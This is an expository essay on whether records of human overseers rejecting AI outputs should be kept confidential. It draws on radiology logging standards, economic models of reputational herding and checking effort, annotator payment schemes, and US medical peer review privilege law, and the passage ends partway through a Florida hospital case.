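# Confidential Records of Human Disagreement with AI: Candor, Negligence and the Evidence from Peer Review Privilege

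## What overseers record when they disagree with AI, and who can read it

Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious decisions often have a person, the overseer, who can accept, change or reject its outputs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. When an overseer disagrees with an output, the software usually records an override, a rejection, a low rating or a written comment. These disagreement records help developers and buyers find where a system goes wrong. They also show how the overseer works, so managers, courts and regulators may want to read them.

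Keeping the records confidential could make overseers more candid, meaning more willing to report findings that are unwelcome or could be used against them. It could also hide rubber-stamping, the habit of approving AI outputs without examining them. Radiology is a good place to start because its software makers have already had to decide how to record an objection.

### One rejected finding

A radiologist checks a chest CT scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs. The AI has marked a spot as a clot. The radiologist studies it, judges it to be a flaw in the image, and clicks to reject the finding.

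IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) specifies what compliant software should do with that click. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes rules that let medical systems from different makers exchange data, and it issued this one for trial use. The software creates a file that gives the finding one of six statuses: accepted, modified, rejected, added (for something the AI missed), unassessed, or unable to assess. If a person made the assessment, the file must include their name and organization, with the date and time. The file is stored with the scan in the patient's imaging study. Clinicians who open the scan later don't see the AI's finding, but the archive keeps it, and staff with the right access can retrieve it for quality checks.

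So the template records the decision and the name but has no field for the reason. The committee also left open whether to grade rejections by severity. It thought grades might interest developers, regulators and hospital quality staff but would be "not particularly useful for imaging physicians". Radiologists give their reasons in their written reports, if they record them at all. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, describe radiologists who now add a statement about why they are countering the AI's false alarms, and consider this low-value work that slows people down and breeds resentment.

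The vendor holds the data on time spent. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism at one large health system. The AI company's logs recorded radiologists' names, whether and for how long each one accessed the alert, and when they opened the scan and signed the report. One objection can thus leave records in an archive, a report and a company's database, and a rule that protects one of these does not automatically protect the others.

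Approvals leave much less of a record. When a hospital uses the IHE format to monitor performance, any finding that nobody marks as wrong automatically counts as accepted, so the archived record is the same whether or not anyone checked the finding carefully. Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)*, the proposal that led to the standard. If the AI finds no collapsed lung and the radiologist's report does not mention one, they asked, has the radiologist confirmed the AI's result or missed the same thing? They left the question open.

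Software can also infer disagreement from a radiologist's report, even if the radiologist never clicks a reject button. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a national registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI results with the text of radiology reports. ACR gives participating hospitals their rates of agreement and disagreement alongside national benchmarks. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI can avoid this record only by writing a report that agrees with it, and one who did so out of fear would be changing the diagnosis.

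### What the records are for

Rejecting the false clot corrects the patient's report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight. It distinguishes this from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor many outputs for problems and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. The correction helps the patient whether or not anyone stores it, but systemic and compliance oversight need the stored record, or something like it, because they work on patterns across many cases. The oversight signal is the information about AI errors that disagreement records carry to people who can correct, retrain or withdraw the system.

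*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI outputs with radiologists' reports for 650 examinations and found discrepancies in 546 (84%). A chest radiologist who reviewed the discrepant cases sided with the original report in all but two. The test of agreement was strict, requiring a match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules, and 206 of the 546 cases involved no nodule that called for action. Even so, a hospital with similar results would have good reason to ask whether it should keep the product.

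More often, disagreements with AI seem to go unreported. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reported on a March 2026 session of the European Congress of Radiology where the radiologist Hugh Harvey estimated that colleagues who use AI see discrepancies in perhaps 5% to 10% of their reports. Harvey added that anyone going by the published safety data would think the products nearly faultless, because so few people publish these discrepancies. Part of the reason is that busy radiologists will not search through documentation for an email address to send a vendor a single case.

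Developers would also like to use rejections as training labels, marked examples from which a model learns. But under the IHE definitions, "rejected" means that the assessor considers the finding incorrect, and the standard includes no process for checking whether the assessor was right. IHE cautions that without such processes the assessments are of limited use for retraining.

Some AI outputs may have no clear right answer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor prefers no treatment and close monitoring. The evidence is mixed and the guidelines leave room for discretion, so both could be partly right. A developer who trained the model on the doctor's refusal as a simple correction would be teaching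 it that its recommendation was wrong, which the evidence doesn't establish.

### Who reads them

The radiologist's name is what makes the record useful to a manager. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, and a manager who sees such differences may want to rank them. Draft guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to monitor whether staff over-rely on the AI or disregard it. At the congress session, some attendees worried that a disagreement could count against them. Harvey's answer was to look at trends: if the whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is the problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist. This rule is probably sensible most of the time, but it would fail badly in a department where all but one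 careful reader accept whatever the AI says, because the careful reader would be the outlier.

A plaintiff's lawyer gets the record through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. If the mark on the scan was a clot after all and the patient died, the rejection proves that the radiologist saw a warning and dismissed it. Parikh and Lexa cite data suggesting that people hold a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it, and AJMC (2026) notes that legal responsibility still rests largely with physicians. Even so, Shuirman, a partner in a North Carolina law firm, told Kusterbeck that emergency physicians who disagree with a computer's interpretation of a test should document the disagreement and outline their reasons. An objection recorded with reasons can help its author in court far more than a click that records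 only the rejection.

Regulators want to know whether a product is safe across many hospitals. IHE expects aggregate reports to meet part of this need, and expects some regulators and vendors to ask for individual cases with the patient's details removed. ACR told the US Food and Drug Administration, which clears medical AI for sale, that its registry continuously monitors agreement between AI and radiologists' reports and lets hospitals re-identify the source data locally. A developer who plans to retrain the AI needs the image, the AI's output and the corrected answer. Regulators and developers have little use for the radiologist's name, but both would want to know whether forty rejections came from forty radiologists or from one.

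Patients may also end up reading these records. In the survey *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 201 of 222 respondents felt that physicians who disagree with an AI should give a comprehensive explanation of why.

### Anonymity, confidentiality, privilege and immunity

People often use these words loosely, as if they all meant secrecy. Applied to the rejected clot, they come apart.

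A record is anonymous if nobody can tell who made it. The IHE file is not anonymous, because it must include a human assessor's name. Deleting the name might not be enough if the duty roster shows who was reading scans when the record was made.

Confidentiality means that a few people know who wrote a record and may not pass it on. The Assess-AI registry comes close to this. *Assess AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) added information about the reporting physician in August 2024. The registry uses de-identified physician identifiers, which hide the radiologist from outsiders, but according to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, a hospital investigating a rise in disagreement can match them to its own records behind its firewall. Whether this amounts to confidentiality depends on what the hospital allows its staff to do once they know who disagreed.

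Privilege is a legal rule that keeps a record out of court proceedings. If it covered the record of the rejection, the plaintiff's lawyer could not obtain it, but the head of department could still read all of it and act on it.

Immunity is a promise not to punish a person for what a record reports or for reporting it. With immunity, the whole hospital could know that the radiologist had dismissed a real clot, and the manager could use the case for teaching but not for discipline. A hospital's promise not to discipline helps a radiologist who mainly fears the boss, whom privilege does little to protect, but it does little for one who mainly fears a lawsuit.

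In medical peer review, clinicians assess another clinician's work, usually in a hospital committee. US states have for decades shielded these committees' records from discovery in lawsuits, hoping that doctors would judge one another candidly. The privilege is therefore the longest-running test of whether protection produces honest criticism.

### Two hypotheses and three teams

According to the candor hypothesis, overseers see AI errors and keep quiet because of who might read the objection. If that is right, protecting the records should raise the number of objections. It should also raise their accuracy, because overseers could object wherever they think the AI is wrong instead of wherever objecting is safe. According to the negligence hypothesis, overseers are not looking. Protection should then change nothing, except that nobody finds out. (Harvey's missing email address is a reminder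 that objections can also fail to arrive because filing them is a nuisance. Confidentiality would not cure that.)

The obvious statistic for choosing between the hypotheses is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that overseers change or reject. It cannot do the job. Imagine three teams that each review 2,000 outputs and file 20 objections, all of them correct:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
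|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors among the 2,000 outputs | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Share of outputs the team examines | all | a quarter | all |
| Errors the team finds | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of found errors it files | a quarter | all | all |
| Objections filed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors with no objection on file | 80 | 80 | 5 |

The number of objections filed is the number of errors present multiplied by the share of outputs examined, the share of errors spotted in those outputs, and the share of spotted errors filed. Each team spots 80% of the errors in the outputs it examines. The product is 100 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.25 for Team A, 100 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 for Team B, and 25 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 for Team C. All three come to 20, so nobody can work out the factors from the total alone.

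The right response differs for each team. Team A's members know of 60 errors they have not filed. If confidentiality freed them to file everything they find, objections would rise to 80 and the override rate to 4%. Team B has left 1,500 outputs unexamined, so confidentiality would add no objections and would make the neglect harder to discover. Team C is doing good work on a good system and needs no remedy.

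A jump in objections after a hospital introduces protection therefore suggests Team A, unless the AI also got worse in those months. Without a jump, the hospital could have Team B or Team C. Telling those two apart requires some independent knowledge of how many errors there were to find. Seeded cases are one source, where someone inserts a known AI error to see whether overseers catch it.

Real override rates are just as ambiguous. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations: radiologists may have learned the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendations. They add that institutional incentives, including worry about liability for missed diagnoses, may have pushed radiologists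 towards agreement in either case.

The engagement logs from the same study show naturally occurring groups that roughly resemble the three teams. Radiologists who hovered their cursor over 8% of the AI's alerts agreed with its positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who hovered over 45%. A group in between, at 26%, agreed 91% of the time. The researchers suggest that the low-engagement group was bypassing the alerts and the high-engagement group was vetting them. Hovering is a rough measure, since a radiologist can study a scan closely without hovering over the alert.

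## What theory predicts when disagreement is watched

Overseers may keep quiet about an AI error because they fear a lawsuit or an angry boss, but economists have also studied the role of reputation. Experts want to look competent, and every disagreement is evidence about how competent they are. In models built on this idea, watching experts closely can lead them to withhold real doubts or to voice doubts they don't have.

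### Agreeing in order to look able

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, described managers who ignore their own private information and copy other managers' investments. Copying wastes information, but it can be rational for managers who care about their reputations in the labor market. In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which type they are. Smart managers receive a useful private signal about whether the investment will be profitable, while dumb ones receive noise. Employers watch both decisions, see how the investment turns out, and revise their opinion of each manager.

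Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy each other only if smart managers tended to make similar mistakes, so that disagreeing would make both look dumber. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this condition is unnecessary outside a special case. The second manager will also copy if the evidence already leans far enough one way, because the favored answer is then the best bet for looking right. An overseer who opens a scan after the AI has assessed it is in much the same position as the second manager.

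Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that, in a simple case with two possible answers, such an expert will dissent honestly if and only if the expert's own signal is at least as accurate as the answer that observers already expect. Suppose an AI reports no clot, and such reports are right 95% of the time. A radiologist whose own reading is right 80% of the time thinks there is a clot. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a clot is (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 17%. If the boss will later learn the truth and judge the radiologist by it, the radiologist will agree with the AI, because agreeing gives an 83% chance of looking right.

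This isn't exactly lying, since the AI is probably right. But the radiologist's reading raised the estimated chance of a missed clot from 5% to 17%, and nobody else finds out. Both the patient and a developer looking for errors would want to know.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that even when signals vary continuously, experts who want to look accurate will almost never report exactly what they observed. In their main examples, experts shade their reports toward what observers expect, because an extreme report looks too much like noise. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people did report more truthfully when the answer was more uncertain, though some of their behavior departed from the theory.

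Seniority may add to the caution. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe option, after which nobody learns whether the advice was right, or a risky one with a visible outcome. Accepting an AI output is the safe option if nobody traces missed errors, and overriding it is the risky one. Let G be the reputation gained from a visible success and L the reputation lost from a visible failure. The expert takes the risk only if the chance of success is at least L / (G + L). If L is three times G, the expert must be 75% sure. Making reputation matter more doesn't move this threshold if G and L grow in proportion, so the caution comes from L being larger than G. In this example, a bonus for success worth twice G would lower the threshold to 50%.

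Lukyanov and Vlasova find that experts with better reputations demand stronger evidence if failure becomes more damaging, relative to the rewards of success, as reputation grows. The pattern can reverse where that assumption fails, so a hospital shouldn't take for granted that its most respected radiologists are the ones holding back.

Concern for reputation can also lead people to object without giving their reasons. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who recommends an action and may add a condition for taking it. A competent expert's condition improves the decision, but a bad condition helps reveal that an expert is incompetent. In one numerical example, the condition would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%, yet the expert leaves it out once the top reputational reward is worth more than about three correct decisions. The result depends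 on experts losing more from looking worse than they gain from looking better. A radiologist with the same concern might click "reject" but not write that the spot is a motion artifact that would vanish on a repeat scan, because a colleague could check that claim.

### Seeing the override and seeing the result

So far the observers have seen both what the expert said and what turned out to be true. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, separated the two and found that letting observers see an expert's actions can do harm even where letting them see the consequences helps.

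In Prat's example, an expert receives a signal about whether action 0 or action 1 is correct. Each action is correct half the time. Half of experts are good, and half are bad. A bad expert's signal is random. A good expert's signal always favors action 1 when action 1 is correct, but is equally likely to favor either action when action 0 is correct. As a result, 60% of the experts who receive a signal for action 1 are good, compared with a third of those who receive a signal for action 0.

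If the employer can see the action, experts choose 1 whatever their signal, because choosing 0 can never make them look better and proves they are bad if 1 turns out to be correct. The employer then gets the right decision half the time and learns nothing about anyone's ability. If the employer sees only success or failure, the best way to impress is to be right, so experts follow their signals and are right five times in eight.

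A hospital that followed this example would track how often each radiologist's final reports prove correct, without looking at who overrode the AI. But Prat doesn't recommend hiding actions in every case. If one signal is only slightly more flattering than the other, experts follow their signals even when watched, and watching helps the employer tell good experts from bad ones. Seeing the consequences also makes it safer to see the actions, because an expert who conforms against their own judgment risks a visible failure. Prat infers that organizations shouldn't reveal decisions before the results are in. (Economists have since looked for this kind of conformity in central bank committees.)

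The employer gains most from opening the record afterwards in the same situations where it should have promised to keep it confidential. If the employer alone controls access to the record, experts have reason to doubt that promise.

Revealing consequences can also lower the quality of decisions when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. Judging experts by results encourages them to choose the answer most likely to be right. For the radiologist with a 17% suspicion, that answer is "no clot", although a missed clot could be fatal and a second look would do little harm. A hospital that scores radiologists on plain accuracy could therefore discourage the objections it most needs.

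### Objecting in order to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, reaches the opposite prediction with a model that combines two features reputational models usually lack. Workers know how skilled they are, and they see an algorithm's forecast as well as their own private evidence. High-skill workers forecast better than the algorithm and would ideally trust themselves, while low-skill workers forecast worse and would ideally always follow it. A manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and the outcome.

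That arrangement can't last. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove high skill, and everyone would want to override it. In the equilibrium Weitzner describes, low-skill workers sometimes override the algorithm even though it is more accurate than they are. In one example, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, high-skill workers 62% and low-skill workers 55%. When low-skill workers disagree with the algorithm, they defer to it only about 1.5% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 58.5%, so the firm would do better to use the algorithm alone.

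It is doubtful how far this applies to radiology. Weitzner notes that the decisions must be fairly infrequent, because a manager who sees many of them soon learns who is skilled. A radiologist reads thousands of scans, although the hospital may learn the correct diagnosis for only a few. The motive also depends on some workers being better than the algorithm, since otherwise overriding it doesn't show skill. The motive seems most likely to matter where AI and human experts are close in ability and people fear being replaced.

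If Weitzner's argument holds in a workplace, confidentiality could reduce the number of objections and make the remaining ones more accurate. The candor hypothesis instead predicts more objections and better ones. Evaluators therefore need to count objections and check whether they were correct.

Weitzner considers letting only the worker see the algorithm's output, so that the manager can't compare the worker's forecast with it. But the people who maintain the algorithm would still need to see its output, and a firm that had promised secrecy would be tempted to look.

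### The case against secrecy

In all of these models, the expert forms an opinion without effort. A real overseer has to study the scan and may prefer not to. For problems of hidden effort, Prat cites a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström showing that more information about a worker never hurts the employer and usually helps. In Holmström's setting, the employer can write a contract that ties pay to what the employer sees, which the reputational models rule out.

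The same logic appears in recent work on AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can hand a task to an AI and choose whether to check its output. Adding a reward for observable checking widens the range of workers who check and shrinks the range whose use of AI lowers quality, though the size of the benefit varies with ability. An employer can't reward checking if it has agreed not to look at how people work. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, starts from a model in which better AI weakens people's incentive to stay attentive, so the person and the AI together can produce worse results.

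### A small model of checking and speaking

A simple calculation combines the fear of objecting with the temptation not to look. Suppose checking an AI output takes an overseer time and effort worth c. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a check always reveals the error. Filing an objection brings a benefit b, such as credit for a good catch, and a penalty d, such as a manager's irritation. If an error goes through, someone traces it to the overseer with probability q and imposes a punishment s.

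An overseer who has found an error gets b − d by speaking and can expect to lose qs by keeping quiet. The overseer therefore speaks when

d < b + qs.

An overseer who doesn't check faces the expected punishment qs whenever the AI is wrong. One who checks and speaks avoids it and receives b − d instead. Since the AI is wrong only with probability p, checking pays when

p(b − d + qs) > c.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of outputs (p = 0.05), with b = 1, s = 20 and c = 0.1. The table varies the penalty for objecting and the chance that someone traces a missed error.

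| Penalty for objecting (d) | Chance of tracing a miss (q) | Gain from checking | Worth the cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.225 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | No |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.225 | Yes |

In the first row, an overseer who stumbled on an error would report it, because 4.5 is less than 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. But the penalty for speaking leaves it only 0.5 better than silence, and with one error in every 20 outputs, that isn't enough to make anyone look for errors.

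This complicates the earlier comparison of Team A, which found errors and withheld them, with Team B, which mostly didn't look. If Team B neglects its work because objecting brings trouble, protection could make its members start looking, and objections would rise there too. Team A is harder to explain, because nobody in this model would put effort into finding an error and then withhold it. The model can account for Team A only if people come across errors in work they must do anyway, as radiologists do when they read a scan to write the report.

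Cutting d to 0.5 makes checking worthwhile. Cutting q to zero as well completely undoes the improvement, because overseers then have nothing to fear from missing errors. The reasons for protecting objections therefore don't justify hiding missed errors, though in practice one rule can easily do both. The IHE file stores rejections alongside approvals by default, so a court rule that sealed the whole file to protect radiologists who objected would also hide approvals by radiologists who never looked.

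The last row shows another solution, which is to keep the penalty for objecting the same and trace twice as many misses. The arithmetic is the same, but the job is miserable because the overseer now loses 3.5 on each AI error, even when they catch and report it.

The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With d = 0.5 and q = 0.2, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate drops below about 2.2%. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how motivating people to oversee an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the error rate p falls, so a tenfold fall in the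 error rate means at least ten times the pay. More sophisticated payment formulas can slow this growth but can't stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors among the AI's outputs and pay overseers a bonus for correcting them. In the small model, planting an error in one output in 50, with a bonus of 6, adds 0.12 to the gain from checking, which covers the cost of checking even if the AI never errs on its own. But the planted errors have to resemble natural ones, or overseers could learn to spot them and ignore everything else.

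The model leaves out false objections, which matter once d falls below b. At d = 0.5, every objection, right or wrong, yields a net gain of 0.5, so an overseer could benefit from rejecting everything unread. To prevent this, the benefit has to depend on someone confirming the objection. Confidentiality might also reduce b, because nobody gets public credit for an error they report confidentially.

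The model also leaves out professional conscience, which could change the answer. Suppose the overseer cares enough about patients to value preventing an error at 2. With d = 0.5 and q = 0, the gain from checking rises from 0.025 to 0.125, and the overseer checks even though nobody would ever trace a miss. Defenders of secrecy in effect assume that most professionals are like this. The model doesn't estimate how many are, and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows only the direction of each change's effect.

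### Paying annotators to agree

Annotators label or rate AI outputs for training. Their employer often can't confirm an objection before rewarding it, because nobody knows the right answer. One shortcut is to pay annotators for matching the majority.

Suppose 20% of an AI's answers contain a subtle flaw, and annotators notice it in 40% of flawed answers but also imagine one in 5% of sound answers. An annotator who sees a flaw is right two times in three. But most colleagues will miss even a real flaw, so a large group will nearly always vote to approve, and an annotator paid to match the majority will lose the payment by objecting honestly. Paying annotators to match one randomly chosen colleague isn't much better. When one annotator sees a flaw, the colleague will also see one only 28% of the time, so approving would earn the payment 72% of the time.

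Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a fix called peer prediction. The employer converts each annotator's report into a forecast of what a colleague will report. In this example, a report of a flaw becomes a forecast that the colleague has a 28% chance of reporting one, and an approval becomes a forecast of about 10%. The employer then pays the annotator according to the forecast's accuracy, using a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the annotator's true beliefs. If the penalty is the squared error, an annotator who has seen a flaw expects to lose 0.203 by reporting it and 0.238 by approving, so honest reporting pays better even though the colleague will probably disagree.

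The employer must know how common flaws are and how often annotators notice them, and the annotators must share those beliefs. Each annotator must also expect the others to be honest. If everyone else approves everything unread, an annotator does best by approving too, and the expected penalty drops to about 0.01, compared with an average of 0.10 when everyone is honest. In this example, a team that approves everything unread would earn more than a team of honest annotators.

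Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, removed the need for the employer to know the frequencies. Annotators give their own verdict and predict how others will answer. A verdict scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, and annotators also earn something for good predictions. In the example, when an answer is flawed, 40% of annotators report it, while the group's average prediction (a geometric mean) is about 15%. The objection therefore scores well even though it is a minority view. Approval scores badly because 60% approve when the group predicted about 82%.

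The method needs many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and update them rationally. Honesty is again a best response only if others are honest. Annotators from different cultures or professions may not share those beliefs, and they may hold the minority views most worth hearing. Both methods also need several people to judge the same output, so they can't be used for a radiologist reading alone. Neither method protects an annotator from a manager who reads the objection and dislikes it.

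## What the medical peer review privilege protects in court

A payment formula can reward people for objecting honestly, but it can't stop others from using those objections against them. US courts have spent more than half a century handling disputes over whether patients' lawyers can use what doctors write and say about one another's work. Nobody wrote the resulting rules with AI in mind, but a hospital that logs its radiologists' rejections of AI findings may still have to base its legal arguments on those rules.

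### A judge's prediction becomes law in every state

Frank Bredice, a patient at Doctors Hospital in Washington, died in December 1966. In the malpractice suit over his death, the plaintiff asked for the minutes of any hospital committee that had discussed it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970). Judge Corcoran thought doctors could not criticize one another constructively if they feared that a suggestion would be used as "a denunciation of a colleague's conduct in a malpractice suit". He wrote that opening the minutes to discovery, except where a plaintiff showed exceptional necessity, "would result in terminating such deliberations".

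As stated, the prediction is doubtful. Accreditation depended on these meetings and on a review of the hospital's clinical work at least monthly, so a hospital that stopped holding them would have risked its accreditation. More likely, doctors would have kept meeting but said less. The opinion mentions testimony from one doctor but cites no committee whose members stopped speaking up after its minutes were disclosed. Corcoran also gave a reason unrelated to candor, which was that what somebody later thought of the treatment isn't relevant to the case.

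A federal judge who soon faced the same question, in *Gillman v. United States*, called it a "dilemma of both sides being right". Legislatures have mostly sided with the hospitals. According to *Odd Man Out* (Kels, 2013), all 50 states and the District of Columbia protect peer review materials to some degree, but the protection varies widely and courts tend to read it narrowly. A judge explained in *Spinks v. Children's Hospital National Medical Center* that the District passed its statute partly to codify *Bredice*. The statute covers a committee's minutes, analyses and findings, but not patients' health records or statements that people submit to the committee. Kentucky's statute covers retrospective reviews of health workers' competence, and legislators clarified in 2018 that it applies in malpractice suits, according to DBL Law's *KY Supreme Court Expands Medical Peer Review Privilege*.

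Congress first addressed a different fear, that a doctor who criticizes a colleague will have to pay that colleague damages. In the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, it found that the threat of such liability "unreasonably discourages physicians" from taking part in peer review. The Act gives reviewers immunity from damages if the review meets certain standards, except in civil rights suits. It does not make the records of the review privileged, so under federal law the minutes could still be read out in court even if the reviewer was immune from damages.

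### Two refusals

Hospitals have asked federal judges to recognize the privilege that Congress did not enact. Kels recounts how the Supreme Court considered a similar privilege in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). A Wharton School professor complained of discrimination after the university denied her a promotion, and the university wanted to withhold colleagues' confidential assessments to protect the integrity of academic peer review. The justices unanimously declined to create a privilege, partly because Congress had already weighed academic confidentiality against enforcing discrimination law.

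In *Virmani v. Novant Health Incorporated* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit extended that reasoning to hospitals. Ashutosh Virmani, an obstetrician-gynecologist in North Carolina, accidentally punctured a patient's iliac artery in 1994. A hospital committee then reviewed 102 of his cases and judged 24 problematic, and the hospital ended his right to practice there. Virmani sued, alleging that the hospital disciplined non-Indian doctors less harshly, and asked for 20 years of peer review records. The trial court ordered the hospital to hand over its competency reviews of obstetrician-gynecologists from 1982 to 1997, and the appeals court upheld the order.

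A patient can prove negligent treatment without the committee's minutes, because the negligence happened before the committee met. Virmani's complaint was about the review itself, so the files on other doctors were perhaps the only evidence that could prove it.

The hospital's best argument came from *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), where the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy. The Court reasoned that patients would not make damaging admissions without the privilege, so recognizing it would deprive courts of little evidence. The hospital argued that reviewers would likewise stop speaking openly without a privilege for peer review. The appeals court replied that Virmani wanted to compare how the hospital had treated different doctors, not to find a careless remark, and that evidence of unequal treatment would disappear only if the unequal treatment stopped.

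The *Jaffee* argument also rests on a disputed assumption, that people would keep quiet without a privilege. If they would, the privilege loses little evidence, but if they would have spoken anyway, it hides real evidence without making them more candid. The judges in *Virmani* suspected that many doctors would have spoken anyway, out of a sense of obligation to the public and a wish to keep standards high, and cited another judge's remark that most physicians feel an ethical duty to the profession. Neither the court nor the hospital, which assumed that doctors are fearful, had measured whether doctors would speak without the privilege.

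Most federal trial courts have since refused the privilege, even in malpractice suits. Kels describes a minority that grant it, including in a 2010 case over a clinical trial at the National Institutes of Health and a 2012 case over a fatal infection after surgery in Chicago. Kels wants a uniform federal privilege because doctors decide how frankly to speak before they know what kind of lawsuit will follow. That is a good argument for clear rules if fear of lawsuits is what keeps doctors quiet. Court opinions are good evidence of what a lawyer can obtain and what judges believe about doctors, but they can't establish that this fear keeps doctors quiet, because judges can't observe the same committee with and without protection.

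### How a document becomes patient safety work product

Congress went further in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a federal privilege for patient safety work product. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine had estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals, and had warned that fear of discovery might discourage hospitals from looking for them. State privileges also discouraged hospitals from sharing reviews with outsiders, since doing so could destroy the protection. The Supreme Court of Florida set out the Act's definition of patient safety work product in an opinion reprinted in Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017).

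A hospital starts by joining a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects reports from many providers and looks for patterns. It also sets up a patient safety evaluation system, its internal process for collecting and analyzing information to report. A document can then qualify in three ways:

- The hospital prepares it for the patient safety organization and reports it there. It must also be capable of improving safety or quality.
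- The patient safety organization produces it in its own safety work.
- It records the deliberations or analysis of the evaluation system, or reveals that the hospital made a report.

Under the first route, federal regulations protect the document from the moment it enters the hospital's system, provided the hospital will later report it.

Under the Act, a patient's chart doesn't count as patient safety work product, and neither do bills, discharge paperwork or other original records of patients and providers. The Act also excludes information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from the evaluation system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the patient safety organization. In 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services added that work product doesn't include anything a hospital prepares to meet a government oversight requirement.

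The Act strongly protects whatever is left. Work product is exempt from discovery and subpoenas in state and federal cases, and anyone who discloses it without authority risks a fine. A judge can release it for a criminal trial after examining it privately, and a hospital can release it if every provider identified in it agrees. A hospital may also give it to the Food and Drug Administration when it concerns a product the agency regulates, or share it in a form that identifies nobody. The Act does not let an injured patient obtain work product by showing a need for it.

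### Florida opens the records

Florida's voters took the opposite course in 2004. Until then, state law had kept hospitals' incident reports confidential. The Florida Senate's *Senate Staff Analysis and Economic Impact Statement* (2005) attributed this confidentiality to a belief that staff would report more if nobody would blame them, but offered no evidence for that belief.

In November 2004, 81.2% of Florida voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution. It gives patients access to any record a hospital or doctor makes or receives in the course of business about an "adverse medical incident". The term covers negligence and any other act or neglect that caused or could have caused an injury, and it specifically includes incidents that peer review committees consider. Patients can also read about incidents involving other patients, with those patients' names removed.

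Legislators then passed a statute that implemented the amendment but would have greatly weakened it. The statute limited patients to final reports about incidents that happened after the vote and involved conditions like their own, and it barred them from using the records in a lawsuit. Trial judges disagreed about whether the amendment needed a statute to take effect. The Supreme Court of Florida settled these questions in *Florida Hospital Waterman, Inc. v. Buster* (2008), which involved two malpractice suits. It held that the amendment took effect without legislation and applied to records that already existed, and it struck down several of the statute's restrictions.

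Staff who had written reports under a promise of confidentiality thus found that patients could read them. In Prat's model, experts have reason to doubt an employer who promises to keep their decisions secret. Florida's experience suggests that they should also doubt whether legislators and voters will let the employer keep that promise. According to Cole, Scott & Kissane's *Florida Supreme Court Affirms "Patients' Right to Know"* (2008), however, the amendment covers only records, so committee members kept their immunity and their identities stayed confidential.

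The 2005 federal Act gave hospitals another argument for withholding records. Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury that her family blamed on Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville. Her brother asked for records of adverse incidents going back three years before her treatment. The hospital produced the reports that Florida requires and two internal "occurrence reports" about Charles herself. It withheld other occurrence reports, which staff had entered into its patient safety evaluation system, arguing that the Act protected them as work product.

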